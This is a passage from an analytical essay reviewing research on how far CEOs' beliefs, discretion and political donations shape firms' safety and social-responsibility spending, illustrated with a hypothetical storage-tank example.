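Fee and colleagues' result would be strong evidence against personal style if their tests could have detected it. But few CEOs die in office, and their study of deaths had only 109 cases, according to *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023). Suppose that changes in a firm's spending share over a few years normally have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that CEOs' styles have a standard deviation of 1 point. Replacing a CEO with a random successor would raise the standard deviation of changes to √(9 + 2), or about 3.3, an increase of 11%. A standard deviation estimated from 109 cases has a standard error of about 7%, so researchers would often miss this increase. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the study is better evidence against large differences in personal style than against moderate ones.

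Boards also tend to look for continuity. Quigley (2017) describes the argument that a board unable to get its preferred candidate could find someone with a similar background and decision-making style. In the formula above, a correlation of 0.9 between predecessor and successor would cut the added variance from 2σ² to 0.2σ², however much each CEO personally decided. Jenter and colleagues found that after sudden deaths the median firm named a permanent successor in 15 days, and fewer than a quarter of successors came from outside. An insider who takes over within two weeks may well keep the old budget. Such continuity weakens the null result as evidence about a leader's power, but it also means that a new CEO often changes spending little.

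Jenter and colleagues collected a larger sample of 449 American CEO deaths between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. Like Fee and colleagues, they found no change in average performance. After sudden deaths, however, performance moved more than at comparable firms, both up and down. The typical change in return on assets was 1.3 percentage points larger, and the typical change in profit margin was 3.9 points larger. Improvements at some firms cancelled out declines at others, so the average stayed the same. They found no such difference after deaths that followed an illness, perhaps because the illness had already disrupted the firm or given it time to prepare. Fee and colleagues had pooled both kinds of death, which would have diluted any effect.

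The larger sample gives less support to the idea that leaders set spending priorities. Dividends, cash holdings and sales growth varied significantly more after sudden deaths, but investment and research spending did not. Share prices fell by at least 13% after a tenth of sudden deaths and rose by at least 11% after another tenth, and these movements predicted later profits much better than they predicted changes in policy. So the evidence that individual CEOs affect how well a firm performs is stronger than the evidence that they affect what it spends money on. Many of the firms were small, though, with median assets of $92 million.

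Wernicke and colleagues estimate the CEO's share of CSR at 26.9% after unplanned departures and normal retirements. This does not contradict Fee and colleagues' result, because the estimate includes some changes that would have happened without a new CEO, whereas Fee and colleagues looked for changes beyond the normal amount.

### Illness without a successor

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, studied CEOs who were hospitalized but kept their jobs, so the choice of a successor could not affect the results. They compared how firms performed as their exposure to the same CEO varied, which also ruled out the match between CEO and firm as an explanation. Their data covered 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, describes these firms as small and medium-sized.

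Profitability and investment fell when CEOs were in hospital. The effects were larger for younger CEOs, in growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled people. Performance did not suffer in the same way when other senior executives were in hospital, which suggests that the results reflect something specific to the CEO's role and not only the inconvenience of losing a manager.

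This is good evidence that a CEO's work matters to a firm of that size, but poor evidence about the CEO's priorities. If Ruiz and Olsen each spent a month in hospital, both firms might put off investment decisions and lose money, and a researcher would see similar drops at both. Ruiz's delayed project might be the valves and Olsen's a new sales office, but the researcher couldn't tell that from total investment.

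### From leaders to beliefs

None of these designs isolates a belief, and the movers method may miss the beliefs that matter most for safety. Ruiz thought her old firm's tanks were dangerous because of an engineering report on them. At a new firm with safer tanks, she could reasonably spend less, and the method would show no consistent style even though her beliefs had determined both budgets. She would be more likely to bring a general distrust of old equipment, or a strong concern for the neighbours, to the new firm. Carry-over is therefore better evidence about values and lasting outlooks than about estimates of a particular risk.

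A CEO's death removes all of their characteristics at once, so researchers can learn more by recording one characteristic beforehand and testing whether firms change in the predicted direction when they lose it. Betzer, Lee and colleagues did this for breadth of experience, using 164 sudden deaths and 345 other unplanned departures. The broader the departing CEO's experience, the worse the share price reacted.

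Cai and colleagues used the same approach for CSR. When a CEO with non-profit experience left unexpectedly and was replaced by one without it, the firm's CSR scores fell compared with those of firms where neither CEO had such experience. The fall was larger where the board had few candidates and so less chance to pick a style on purpose. This is the best evidence here that something about a leader affects conduct towards people other than shareholders. It is still incomplete, because boards chose the successors and they ran this test on ratings rather than emissions.

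Testing whether beliefs affect spending would require a record, made before the departure, of how dangerous each CEO and successor thought a hazard was, along with several years of data on spending to address it. If Ruiz died suddenly and her successor shared Olsen's view of the tanks, researchers would predict a smaller valve budget. If her successor shared her estimate of 39%, they would predict a steady budget, even if the two differed in age, training and politics. Researchers would need many such cases, and unplanned departures are scarce even without requiring records of what the CEOs believed.

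## When executives have room to act on their beliefs

Even if researchers had such records, a successor's estimate of the danger would predict the valve budget only at firms where the successor was free to change it. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein added this condition to upper echelons theory in 1987. They called this freedom managerial discretion. Owners, rivals, regulators and a lack of money can all reduce it by limiting the leader's options. They hoped the idea would reconcile the theory with population ecology. Circumstances largely determine what a firm does when discretion is low, and the leader matters much more as discretion increases.

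A rough formula, simpler than anything Hambrick and Finkelstein proposed, makes the consequences for a forecaster easier to see:

budget = usual budget + d × (leader's preferred budget − usual budget)

Here d is the leader's discretion, from 0 to 1, and the usual budget is what a firm in that position would spend under a typical leader. Suppose the usual safety budget is 2% of spending and Ruiz wants 4%. If d is 0.25, her firm spends 2.5%, and if d is 1, it spends 4%. If Olsen wants 2%, his firm spends 2% at any value of d. Across many firms, leaders' preferences contribute d² times the variance of those preferences to the variance in budgets, so halving d cuts that contribution to a quarter.

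### Industry, organisation and executive

Hambrick and Finkelstein traced executives' discretion to the industry, the organisation and the executive. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviewed 45 empirical studies of the idea. Executives have more options in industries where competing products differ a lot, the market is growing and demand is hard to predict. They have fewer where a handful of firms dominate, regulation is heavy, or powerful suppliers and customers can dictate terms.

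Executives at two firms in the same industry can still differ in how much room they have to act. Large, old organisations have settled routines and cultures, and employees whose influence depends on the present arrangements may resist a new plan. Money already sunk in plant and equipment ties a firm to its current course, while spare cash, unused borrowing capacity and available talent give it alternatives. If Ruiz's firm has $100 million in the bank and Olsen's is close to its borrowing limit, only Ruiz can order $30 million of valves without asking a lender.

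Executives' room to act also depends on their own psychology, because they can only choose options that they notice and think they can carry out. In a 1982 study that Wangrow and colleagues describe, researchers interviewed executives at 33 firms about their locus of control, or how far they thought outcomes depended on their own actions. Firms whose leaders believed strongly in their own influence innovated more, took more risks and planned further ahead. In large firms, though, the belief was related only to how proactive the firm was, which suggests that size limits what a confident leader can do.

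Including psychology in the definition of discretion makes the concept harder to use. If Olsen never considers early replacement, we could say either that his beliefs keep him from using the discretion he has or that he has little discretion. Wangrow and colleagues ask for measures that separate discretion from the traits that are supposed to produce it. For forecasting, it's clearer to define discretion by the external limits on a leader and to study the leader's outlook separately.

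### Scores for industries

The standard scores for executives' discretion in different industries come from Hambrick and Abrahamson's *Assessing Managerial Discretion Across Industries* (1995). They asked a panel of academics to rate 17 industries, and securities analysts largely agreed with the ratings. They then used regression to estimate how much weight the panel had implicitly given to features such as growth and research spending, and applied those weights to 53 more industries. On a seven-point scale, computers scored 6.62, hotels 4.67 and natural gas transmission 2.01. Ratings tended to be higher in industries with more market growth, research spending and advertising, and lower in capital-intensive ones. Regulation and unstable demand had no clear relationship with the ratings, although Hambrick and Finkelstein had expected them to matter.

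These scores have held up fairly well over time. When Hambrick and Quigley recalculated them from data for 1992 to 2011, the new scores correlated at about 0.80 with the originals. But the recalculation mainly tests whether industries kept the same features, not whether the panel weighed those features correctly. Wangrow and colleagues noted that nobody had replicated the 1995 study, and that only four of the 45 studies they reviewed examined where discretion comes from. Many researchers assume that research spending or advertising indicates discretion, which is circular if they then use discretion to explain research spending.

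There is some evidence that executives' outlooks differ more in industries that give them more freedom. Abrahamson and Hambrick (1997), in *Attentional Homogeneity in Industries*, used software to analyse letters to shareholders in 14 industries. The more discretion an industry offered, the more its firms' letters differed in focus. Firms write these letters for investors, so they are an imperfect guide to what executives privately think.

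American regulators controlled airlines' routes and fares until the late 1970s, which allows a test within a single industry. Goll, Johnson and Rasheed found that top executives' age, tenure and education were related to airlines' business strategy after deregulation but not before, as the theory predicts. Haj Youssef (2017), in *The effects of inter- and intra-cultural variations on managerial discretion*, objects that the study did not control for airlines' size, culture or finances. Airlines with heavy investments or rigid cultures may have been slow to use their new freedom.

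The evidence from CEO effects is less consistent. Hambrick and Quigley found that the CEO effect rose steadily from low- to high-discretion industries, but only with their new method. They used that expected pattern to argue that the method was better than the old ones, so counting it as strong support for the theory would be circular. Wasserman, Anand and Nohria found that CEOs had a larger effect on firms' stock-market valuations where opportunities were scarce, perhaps because one good choice matters more when there are few to make.

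### Scores for countries

Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, compared matched samples of firms in the United States, Germany and Japan over 15 years. They expected national values, share ownership patterns and the way boards work to constrain CEOs more in some countries than in others. CEOs consistently accounted for more of the variation in firm performance in the United States than in Germany or Japan.

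*Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011) extended the comparison to 15 countries. This time, a panel of experts rated how much discretion CEOs of listed firms have in each country. Ratings were higher in countries with individualist values, tolerance of uncertainty and looser social norms. They were also higher where share ownership is dispersed, the legal system derives from English common law and employers can hire and fire easily. The United States ranked first and Sweden sixth. CEOs also had larger effects on performance in countries with higher ratings.

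With only fifteen countries, it is hard to separate the effects of six institutions that often occur together. Some national estimates also come from small samples, such as the Swedish CEO effect of 9.88%, which is based on 25 companies. Freedom to act also differs from job security. In a later study of six countries, Crossland and Chen found that CEOs were most likely to lose their jobs for poor performance in the United States and least likely in Japan.

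### Private and listed firms

Most of this research covers listed companies, because their accounts are public, but frontier AI developers include private companies too. Quigley, Chirico and Baù knew of no earlier attempt to measure the CEO effect in private companies when they wrote *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* (2022).

The researchers had good reasons to expect CEOs to have less effect on results in private firms. A private firm often has a few large owners, who can quickly stop a plan they dislike, whereas thousands of shareholders find it hard to act together. Private firms also tend to have less capital and pay more to borrow, so a CEO may be unable to afford a bold plan. Their CEOs tend to be cautious because many have most of their own wealth in the firm, while the stock options given to CEOs of listed companies reward taking large risks.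 If successive CEOs are all cautious, the firm's results will vary little from one CEO to the next.

There were also reasons to expect CEOs of private firms to have more room to act on their beliefs than CEOs of public firms. They do not have to meet quarterly earnings forecasts, they face fewer rules on disclosure and board oversight, and they can move into niches with little competition. In a survey of finance chiefs, the leading reason for staying private was to keep control of decisions.

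Sweden was a good place to test this because both private and listed firms there must report their accounts to the government. Quigley and colleagues studied 1,501 private and 178 listed firms from 1997 to 2013, using employment records to identify the CEOs. They left out firms with fewer than 250 employees and those that had only one CEO in the period. Both groups averaged about four CEOs per firm, with similar tenures, so the chance differences that Fitza warned about should inflate the estimates for both groups to a similar degree.

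CEOs accounted for 23.8% of the variation in return on assets at private firms and 16.6% at listed ones. The private firms were smaller and more profitable on average, so Quigley and colleagues also matched 174 private firms with 174 listed ones by industry, average profitability and average assets. In the matched sample, the gap was wider, with CEOs accounting for 27.6% of the variation at private firms and 16.4% at listed ones. Lasting differences between firms accounted for 22.5% at the matched private firms and 46.9% at the listed ones. The CEO effect was also larger at private firms on three other financial measures.

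Profits varied more at private firms than at listed ones, so the larger percentage of variance attributed to CEOs at private firms also means a larger effect in absolute terms. The variance estimates for the matched samples imply that CEOs' contributions had a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points of return on assets at private firms and 4.8 at listed ones.

Quigley and colleagues could not establish why CEOs mattered more at private firms. Those firms had more debt, less spare cash and lower scores on a measure of strategic risk, all of which should have made their CEOs matter less. Freedom from the stock market may have outweighed those limits, or private firms' CEOs may vary more in ability, in which case the larger effect would not be evidence about discretion. The "private" label is also broad. One of the paper's examples is the electricity company Vattenfall, which belongs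 to the Swedish state, and its CEO's position has little in common with that of an entrepreneur who owns most of a company. The study measured profits, so it does not show whether safety budgets also differ more between CEOs at private firms.

### Freedom without change

Quigley and colleagues also quote a warning from Hambrick and Finkelstein: "Discretion allows change and variations but does not ensure it." A forecaster who knows that Olsen has no options can predict a steady budget without knowing his beliefs. If Olsen has many options, his beliefs become worth studying, but he may still prefer not to change anything. A small CEO effect at private firms therefore would not have proved that their CEOs lacked discretion, because they could have been free to act but cautious.

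Buchholtz, Amason and Rutherford, whose study Wangrow and colleagues summarise, found that firms with more resources gave more to charity. Executives' discretion over donations accounted for this link, presumably because more resources gave them more to donate. When the researchers included the top team's values, discretion no longer had a significant effect of its own. This fits the idea that resources give executives the freedom to spend on outsiders and that values influence how they use that freedom. But the measures of discretion and giving both came from survey answers, and executives who like to think of themselves as generous may overstate both.

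### Founders, votes and board seats

Founders can keep control of a company long after they have sold most of it, because some companies issue shares with unequal voting rights. If Ruiz had founded her firm and owned 15% of the shares, each with ten votes, and the remaining shares had one vote each, she would have about 64% of the votes. She would keep her majority until her stake fell to about 9%.

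Shareholders normally elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the CEO. With 64% of the votes, Ruiz could usually replace a board that opposed her valve programme. Investors sometimes bargain for protection against this, such as the right to fill certain board seats or veto large expenditures, so a founder's share of the votes is not enough to establish how much control she has. Ruiz's votes also would not oblige a bank to lend her the $30 million.

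Quigley and Hambrick (2012) studied firms where the previous CEO stayed on as chair. According to Wangrow and colleagues, they found that new CEOs at these firms shifted fewer resources, sold fewer businesses and replaced fewer senior executives, and that all three kinds of change increased once the predecessor left. Boards that want continuity may be more likely to keep the old CEO as chair, which would explain part of the difference. More generally, *The board chair effect across countries* reports that Withers and Fitza found that both chairs and CEOs have a significant effect on firms' performance.

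The evidence on founders mostly concerns results. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira used data for 1992 to 1999 to test whether firms with powerful CEOs have larger swings in performance. They measured power by whether the CEO was a founder, held several top titles or was the only executive on the board. Founder status was most consistently associated with larger swings, and all three measures had stronger associations in high-discretion industries. According to Haj Youssef, the industry's level of discretion had no significant relationship with the swings by itself, so discretion seems to make little difference if the CEO lacks the power to use it.

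We would expect larger swings if founders push through decisions that a stronger board would have softened, but the swings might also occur because founders tend to run younger and riskier firms. Either way, the study does not establish that founders with control invest more or less than hired CEOs in safety or anything else. The CSR estimates of Wernicke and colleagues don't help here, because they leave out founding CEOs.

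### A failed prediction about countries

If discretion works as the theory claims, executives' characteristics should predict CSR better in countries that give executives more freedom. *Strategic Leaders and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Wang, Devine and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a meta-analysis of 318 samples. Executives' and directors' characteristics accounted for a meaningful amount of the variation in CSR, but country-level discretion made little difference to these relationships. Directors' characteristics were more strongly related to CSR than executives' were.

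This counts against the theory, because the prediction was clear and CSR resembles safety spending more than profits do. A national average may be too crude, since a majority owner in Japan can have more freedom than a hired CEO in the United States. CSR may also vary more for every reason in countries where executives have more freedom, so executives could have more influence there without their characteristics explaining a larger share of the variation. Both explanations are plausible, but neither was part of the original prediction. In American data too, CEOs explained only a modestly larger share of the variation in CSR where discretion was high.

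A newer meta-analysis, *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that context matters a little more. It combined 425 samples and found that the institutional setting altered some of the relationships between CEOs' characteristics and CSR. Most of the characteristics it examined were related to CSR, but their relationships with irresponsible conduct were less consistent, which makes failures such as neglected storage tanks harder to predict from a CEO's biography.

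### Judging one leader's discretion

The national scores helped little with CSR, so an outsider would do better to examine the particular leader's position. One tight constraint can be enough to keep a leader from changing a budget, so averaging the answers to the questions below would be a mistake. The answers also go out of date. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, executives at most American airlines could do little except try to avoid bankruptcy, and passenger demand took three years to recover.

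- Does the leader control a majority of the votes, alone or with reliable allies?
- Who can dismiss the leader, and who chose those people? A predecessor or large investor who chairs the board may limit a CEO who looks powerful on paper.
- How soon will the firm need outside money? A founder with 64% of the votes and six months of cash still has to satisfy lenders or new investors.
- Which employees would be hard to replace, and what would make them leave? They may push a reluctant leader to spend more on safety, or resist one who wants to slow other work to pay for it.
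- What do regulators already require? The leader's beliefs matter mainly for spending beyond that minimum.
- What would rivals do if the firm spent more? A leader who expects to lose customers to cheaper or faster competitors may hold back despite believing that the danger is real.

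## Political donations and social responsibility spending

American law makes political donations public, so researchers can use them as a proxy for an executive's values, often with records from years before the executive ran a company. They have mostly used these records to test whether companies with liberal CEOs get higher corporate social responsibility ratings than those with conservative CEOs.

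### Turning donations into a score

Parties and candidates must report donations above $200 to the Federal Election Commission, whose records give each donor's name, address and occupation. Researchers search these records for CEOs and calculate how each one divided the money between the two main parties. Some use the Democratic share, which runs from 0 to 1, and others use an index from −1 to +1:

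Democratic share = Democratic donations / (Democratic + Republican donations)

ideology index = (Democratic − Republican donations) / (Democratic + Republican donations)

If Ruiz has given $9,000 to Democrats and $1,000 to Republicans, her Democratic share is 0.9 and her index is 0.8. Researchers read a high score as a sign of liberal values and a low one as a sign of conservative values. They expect the scores to predict CSR because the parties' supporters disagree about companies' social responsibilities. *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to go Green?* (Di Giuli and Kostovetsky, 2012) cites a 2007 survey in which 96% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans thought Congress should ensure that companies address social issues.

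Most CEOs of large American companies have a record of political donations. In *The Politics of CEOs*, Cohen, Hazan and colleagues (2019) searched for donations by more than 3,800 people who led S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2017. They found donations by 89% of CEOs at the largest companies (the S&P 500), 82% at mid-sized companies and 72% at smaller ones. More than 57% of the CEOs had given at least two-thirds of the money they donated to Republicans, and 19% had given that share to Democrats. Republican leanings were strongest in energy, manufacturing and chemicals. Those industries also pollute more than most, so a researcher who didn't account for industry could mistake its effects for those of the CEO's politics.

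### What the score misses

Researchers have to decide how to treat CEOs who make no political donations. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky assigned them a Democratic share of 0.5, which counts them as moderates, but their results held when they dropped these CEOs. Heubeck and Ahrens (2025), in *Sustainable by Ideology?*, left out non-donors who had no public political affiliation. They began with 419 CEOs and ended with donations from 216, so their findings may not apply to CEOs who keep their politics private.

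The score also doesn't reflect the total amount a CEO gave. A CEO whose only donation was $250 to a Democrat gets the same extreme score as one who gave $100,000 over twenty years, all to Democrats.

Some donations may be strategic, meaning that they are intended to help the donor's company. The head of a solar panel company, for example, might support Democrats because the party favours clean energy subsidies. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky doubt that this is common. Most managers give far less than the legal limit and mainly to one party, while companies' political action committees (PACs) hedge by supporting both. They also used share price movements after elections to estimate which party was better for each firm, and donations still predicted CSR after they controlled for this. Heubeck and Ahrens excluded donations to non-partisan PACs because they considered them likely to be strategic.

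Researchers usually assume that an adult's politics are stable, but Hudson studied 823 American firms over 21 years and concluded that members of top management teams influence one another's politics. If so, donations that executives make after joining a company may partly reflect the company's influence on them, and a correlation between their politics and the company's conduct could arise because either one affected the other.

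Even a perfectly accurate score based on political donations would measure an executive's values rather than their beliefs about a particular danger, although donations to candidates known for their environmental policies come a little closer to measuring such beliefs.

### Conservative CEOs as fair-weather supporters

In *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, Chin, Hambrick and Treviño studied 249 CEOs and counted only the donations each made in the ten years before becoming CEO. This reduced the company's influence on the donations counted but did not eliminate it, since many new CEOs had presumably worked at the same firm for part of that time.

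Chin and colleagues found evidence for their predictions that liberal CEOs do more to advance CSR than conservative ones and that the difference grows with the CEO's power. The finding about power fits the idea of managerial discretion.

They also predicted that liberal CEOs would emphasise CSR even when profits were low, while conservative CEOs would pursue it only as performance allowed. A simple model for testing such a prediction is:

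CSR = a + b × liberalism + c × profits + d × (liberalism × profits)

In this model, one extra point of profit changes the CSR score by c + d × liberalism. Suppose, for illustration, that liberalism runs from 0 to 1, c is 2 and d is −2. A one-point fall in profit then lowers the CSR score by 2 points under the most conservative CEO and leaves it unchanged under the most liberal. Chin and colleagues found this kind of pattern. In a passage from their paper published in Social Science Space's *Left, Right and CSR* (2013), they call conservative CEOs "fair weather supporters" who advance CSR when they think they can spare the resources.

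For a forecaster, this may be the most useful of the three results. Two companies with similar CSR scores in a good year could differ in a bad one, and their CEOs' political donations would give some indication of which was more likely to cut back. It is less clear that spending on accident prevention would follow the same pattern, because a conservative CEO who sees charity as optional in a bad year may regard maintaining storage tanks as part of running the business.

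Chin and colleagues found that CEOs' ideologies were related to ratings and also to how their companies' PACs divided money between recipients.

### An estimate in dollars

Di Giuli and Kostovetsky tried to estimate how much the political difference in social responsibility costs companies. They studied the 3,000 largest listed American companies from 2003 to 2009, using KLD scores based on 30 possible strengths and 26 possible concerns. They left out KLD's points for female or minority CEOs and directors, because such leaders are more often Democrats and the points would have automatically raised their companies' scores.

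A firm whose CEO had given only to Democrats scored 0.154 standard deviations higher than one whose CEO had given only to Republicans, after controlling for industry, home state, size, finances and other facts about the CEO. This difference is small. If scores followed a bell curve, the Democrat's firm would score higher in about 54 of 100 random pairings of the two kinds of firm. Even if CEOs were split evenly between the two kinds of donor, the difference would account for only 0.6% of the variation in scores (0.154² × 0.25). Wernicke and colleagues attributed 29.8% of the variation in KLD scores to CEOs in a different sample, so political leaning, as measured by donations, probably explains very little of the variation attributed to CEOs.

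To convert KLD scores into dollars, Di Giuli and Kostovetsky compared them with selling, general and administrative expenses, the accounting category for most overheads. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.4% more of this spending, or $44 million a year at the average firm. They then compared firms four standard deviations apart on a combined measure of the politics of the CEO, independent directors, founders and home state. The more Democratic firm's KLD score was 0.4 standard deviations higher, which implies about $18 million a year more CSR spending (0.4 × $44 million). For the average S&P 500 company, the same calculation gives $80 million. Both sums are just under 10% of a typical firm's net income.

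These figures can easily mislead because four standard deviations is a very large political gap. If firms' politics follow a bell curve, it is roughly the gap between the most Democratic firm in 40 and the most Republican firm in 40. Changing only the CEO, from a wholly Republican donor to a wholly Democratic one, gives a much smaller estimate of about $7 million at the average firm (0.154 × $44 million). The $80 million figure is weaker still because Di Giuli and Kostovetsky applied the average link between politics and CSR to the S&P 500, even though they found no statistically significant link among the largest fifth of firms.

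They offer a plausible reason why size matters. CSR improves a huge, well-known company's image enough to be worthwhile under almost any leadership, but it usually costs a small company too much. The link was strongest at mid-sized firms, where they think the costs and benefits are nearly equal and personal preferences can "break the tie". The same reasoning could apply to the valves. Politics would be more likely to affect the decision if the expected savings were $29 million than if they were $5 million or $100 million.

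Di Giuli and Kostovetsky also tried to rule out the matching problem. They found little evidence that firms with high CSR scores were more likely to hire Democrats as CEOs from outside. They then used the voting pattern of the state where a firm's founder went to college to predict the firm's politics, and the link between politics and CSR remained. This test assumes that the college's location affects the firm's later CSR only through the firm's politics, which is debatable because the location might also influence the kind of business a person starts and the people they hire.

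### Ratings and spending

None of the researchers observed a CSR budget. Overheads include office rent, managers' salaries and advertising, and a firm with high overheads may have a high CSR rating for reasons unrelated to politics or generosity. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky got almost the same result after removing advertising, but they acknowledge that other hidden differences between firms could remain.

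Their spending measure is especially poor for accident prevention. New equipment usually counts as capital investment, so most of Ruiz's $30 million for valves would not appear in overheads. Also, only KLD's strengths were linked to higher overheads. Firms with fewer concerns did not have higher overheads, and in some calculations theirs were slightly lower.

A rating may not reflect the size of the spending either. KLD gives one point for a strong health and safety programme, whatever it costs. Ruiz's firm might earn that point by spending $30 million on valves, while Olsen's earns a point for generous charitable giving by donating $300,000. Neither firm would lose a point over its tanks until there was a fine or an accident, because most of KLD's concerns record outcomes. The two firms could therefore have the same score even though Ruiz's spends a hundred times as much and has a much lower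 risk of a tank rupture.

Agencies can also score the same firm differently because they rate different things. Heubeck and Ahrens used environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from the data company LSEG. These scores combine ten categories, including emissions, the workforce, management and the treatment of shareholders. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky left governance out of their KLD scores. LSEG's scores are percentiles, so a firm that improves as fast as its rivals keeps the same score, whereas KLD would give it an extra point. If Ruiz's company buys valves and Olsen's adopts better rules for shareholder votes, the two agencies may disagree about which company should score higher.

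Heubeck and Ahrens studied 233 large and mid-sized American manufacturers from 2016 to 2019 and found that a one-point rise in the CEO's ideology index went with an LSEG ESG score 1.72 points higher the following year, on a scale of 0 to 100. The index runs from −1 to +1, so the difference between its two ends is about 3.4 points in ESG score. Having a CSR committee, which a company can set up for almost nothing, went with a score higher by about the same amount.

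The CEO's politics had no detectable relationship with the environmental part of the score, a weak one with the social part, and the clearest one with governance, which is partly about how well a company treats its own shareholders. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky had found that firms whose leaders and home states were more Democratic had better environmental scores. The studies cover different firms, years and measures of politics, so the rating agency may not be the only reason they disagree. Research on companies' public statements is also mixed. Rutgers' *When Companies Get Political, Money Isn’t Always the Motivator* describes a study in which firms with more liberal employees and managers issued more liberal messages on social topics but put less emphasis on the environment.

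The 1.72-point estimate is also uncertain. Heubeck and Ahrens gave each CEO a single ideology score and used firm fixed effects, so the estimate depends on companies that changed CEO within a four-year period. The estimate rose to 5.6 points when they predicted CEOs' politics from military experience, ethnic minority status and home state. That method works only if those characteristics affect ESG scores solely through the CEO's politics, which is doubtful for military experience. A third method gave 10.9 points, more than six times the first estimate, though all three estimates have the same sign.

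Broader measures of values do not predict ratings much better. In *CEO Values and Corporate ESG Performance*, Li, Tosun and Eshraghi built an index of values from the observable behaviour and characteristics of S&P 500 CEOs. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an ESG rating about 2% higher, which would be roughly one point for a typical firm in Heubeck and Ahrens's sample.

Dividends are better evidence about money because they appear in a company's accounts. Bayat and Goergen (2025) predicted that conservative CEOs would be more likely to pay dividends, pay larger ones and buy back shares, and data on S&P 500 firms from 1997 to 2019 supported these predictions. They argue that ideology affects how CEOs rank the interests of shareholders and employees. Money paid to shareholders can't be spent on safety equipment such as valves, but a firm that keeps the money may spend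 it on acquisitions or leave it in the bank.

### Studies that found no effect of the CEO's politics

In a 2016 study of CEO narcissism and CSR, Petrenko and colleagues found that CEOs' political ideology did not predict CSR. If the true effect is small, we would expect a mix of positive and null results, since many studies would be too small to detect it.

Some CEOs may also be better than others at putting their values into practice. *Dispositional sources of managerial discretion*, a study of Fortune 500 firms, tested two personality traits, extraversion and narcissism. Ideology predicted both CSR and job cuts more strongly when the CEO was an extravert. Narcissism strengthened the link between liberal views and CSR, but did not significantly affect the link between conservative views and job cuts. A supplementary study of working professionals suggested that this was because extraverts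 were better at persuading others to take up an issue, while narcissists overestimated how much freedom they had. If so, an outsider who knows a leader's values would also want to know how well the leader can persuade colleagues.

### Employees and directors

In *Red, blue, and purple firms*, Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017) found that the political ideology of a company's employees predicted advances in CSR and had more influence than that of the CEO or the top management team. They used 1.4 million donations of $200 or more by employees of Fortune 500 companies, according to Penn State's *Research reveals that a donor’s company is best predictor of political leanings*.

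In addition to using ratings, the researchers counted women in top management and checked whether firms offered health cover to employees' same-sex partners, according to their article in LSE Business Review. Liberal-leaning firms did better on both measures. In industries that depend on skilled people, such as technology and finance, the difference amounted to about four more female executives over ten years. Health cover costs a company money, so whether a firm offers it is closer to a measure of spending than a KLD score is.

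Employees' politics mattered more where CSR was rare in the industry, the firm relied heavily on skilled people, or the CEO had been with the organisation for a long time. Gupta and colleagues suggest that firms that rely on skilled people delegate more decisions, and that long-serving CEOs understand their employees' views better than newcomers, who may want change. If they are right, a new CEO's personal views may be a poor guide to what a company does when its experts make many of the decisions.

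The comparison somewhat favours employees over the CEO, though, because averaging many employees' donations cancels out much of the noise, while a CEO's score may depend on two or three cheques. If only 60% of the variation in CEOs' scores reflects real differences in ideology and the rest is noise, the estimate from a simple regression will be only about 60% of the true effect. Part of the CEO's influence may then appear to come from the employees, especially if they and the CEO have similar politics.

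It is also hard to tell whether employees change a company or join it because of what it already does. Gupta and colleagues found that organisations tend to attract people with similar politics. A firm with generous benefits for same-sex couples, for example, may have recruited liberal staff because of those benefits. The records also include only donations above $200, so the data cover only employees with money to spare and an interest in politics.

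Di Giuli and Kostovetsky's results also suggest that a forecaster should look beyond the CEO. Having a board where three-quarters of the independent directors were Democrats, rather than a quarter, was associated with a KLD score about 0.17 standard deviations higher. That is slightly more than the 0.154 difference between a CEO who donated only to Democrats and one who donated only to Republicans. A rise of ten percentage points in the Democratic share of the surrounding state's presidential vote was associated with a score 0.11 standard deviations higher.

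### CEOs who leave it to the president

CEOs with the same values can act differently under different governments. Jeong and Kim (2019), in *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility*, studied 751 American CEOs and found that liberal ones generally had higher CSR and less irresponsible conduct. But liberal CEOs did less CSR when the president was a Democrat, by an average of 18% according to ScienceBlog's *Disagreeing With U.S. President Leads CEOs to Invest More in Social Responsibility*. Irresponsible conduct did not differ significantly by whether the CEO and president shared a party.

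Jeong and Kim suggest that CEOs who share the president's politics expect the government to deliver the social goals they care about, and feel free to concentrate on profits. CEOs who oppose the president think their values are under threat and do more themselves. If this is right, a leader who cares deeply about a problem may spend less on it once confident that someone else will deal with it. Ruiz might put off her valves if she expected the government to pay for them.

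The evidence for this is thin, however. Jeong and Kim's 3,136 yearly observations of firms run from 1994 to 2005, a period with only one change of president, from Bill Clinton to George W. Bush in January 2001. Anything else that affected liberal and conservative CEOs differently before and after that date, such as the collapse of technology shares, could produce the same pattern.

### Good deeds and bad ones

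The broadest current evidence is the 2026 meta-analysis by Ozgen and colleagues, which drew on 420 studies. Liberalism, gender and political connections were the only CEO characteristics that had opposite relationships with responsible and irresponsible conduct. Firms with liberal CEOs tended to have more CSR and less irresponsibility. The null results of individual studies are therefore not typical of the field. However, pooling hundreds of correlations does not solve the matching problem, and many of the studies may share the same weaknesses.

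Other CEO characteristics were less helpful for telling good conduct from bad. Ozgen and colleagues found that companies with more educated CEOs had more CSR but no less irresponsibility. Companies with long-serving CEOs had less of both, and those with narcissistic CEOs had more of both. A study that measures only CSR could therefore make narcissistic CEOs look good for the public. Ozgen told Stevens News (*Are CEO Characteristics Related to a Company's Social Impact?*) that researchers who study responsibility and those who study irresponsibility have seldom communicated with each other.

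Responsible and irresponsible conduct had a moderate positive correlation. This may be because large companies do more of everything and attract more scrutiny, or because some firms use good works to compensate for harm. Whatever the reason, a company's charitable giving or CSR rating is not good evidence that its storage tanks are sound.

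## Climate beliefs and environmental action

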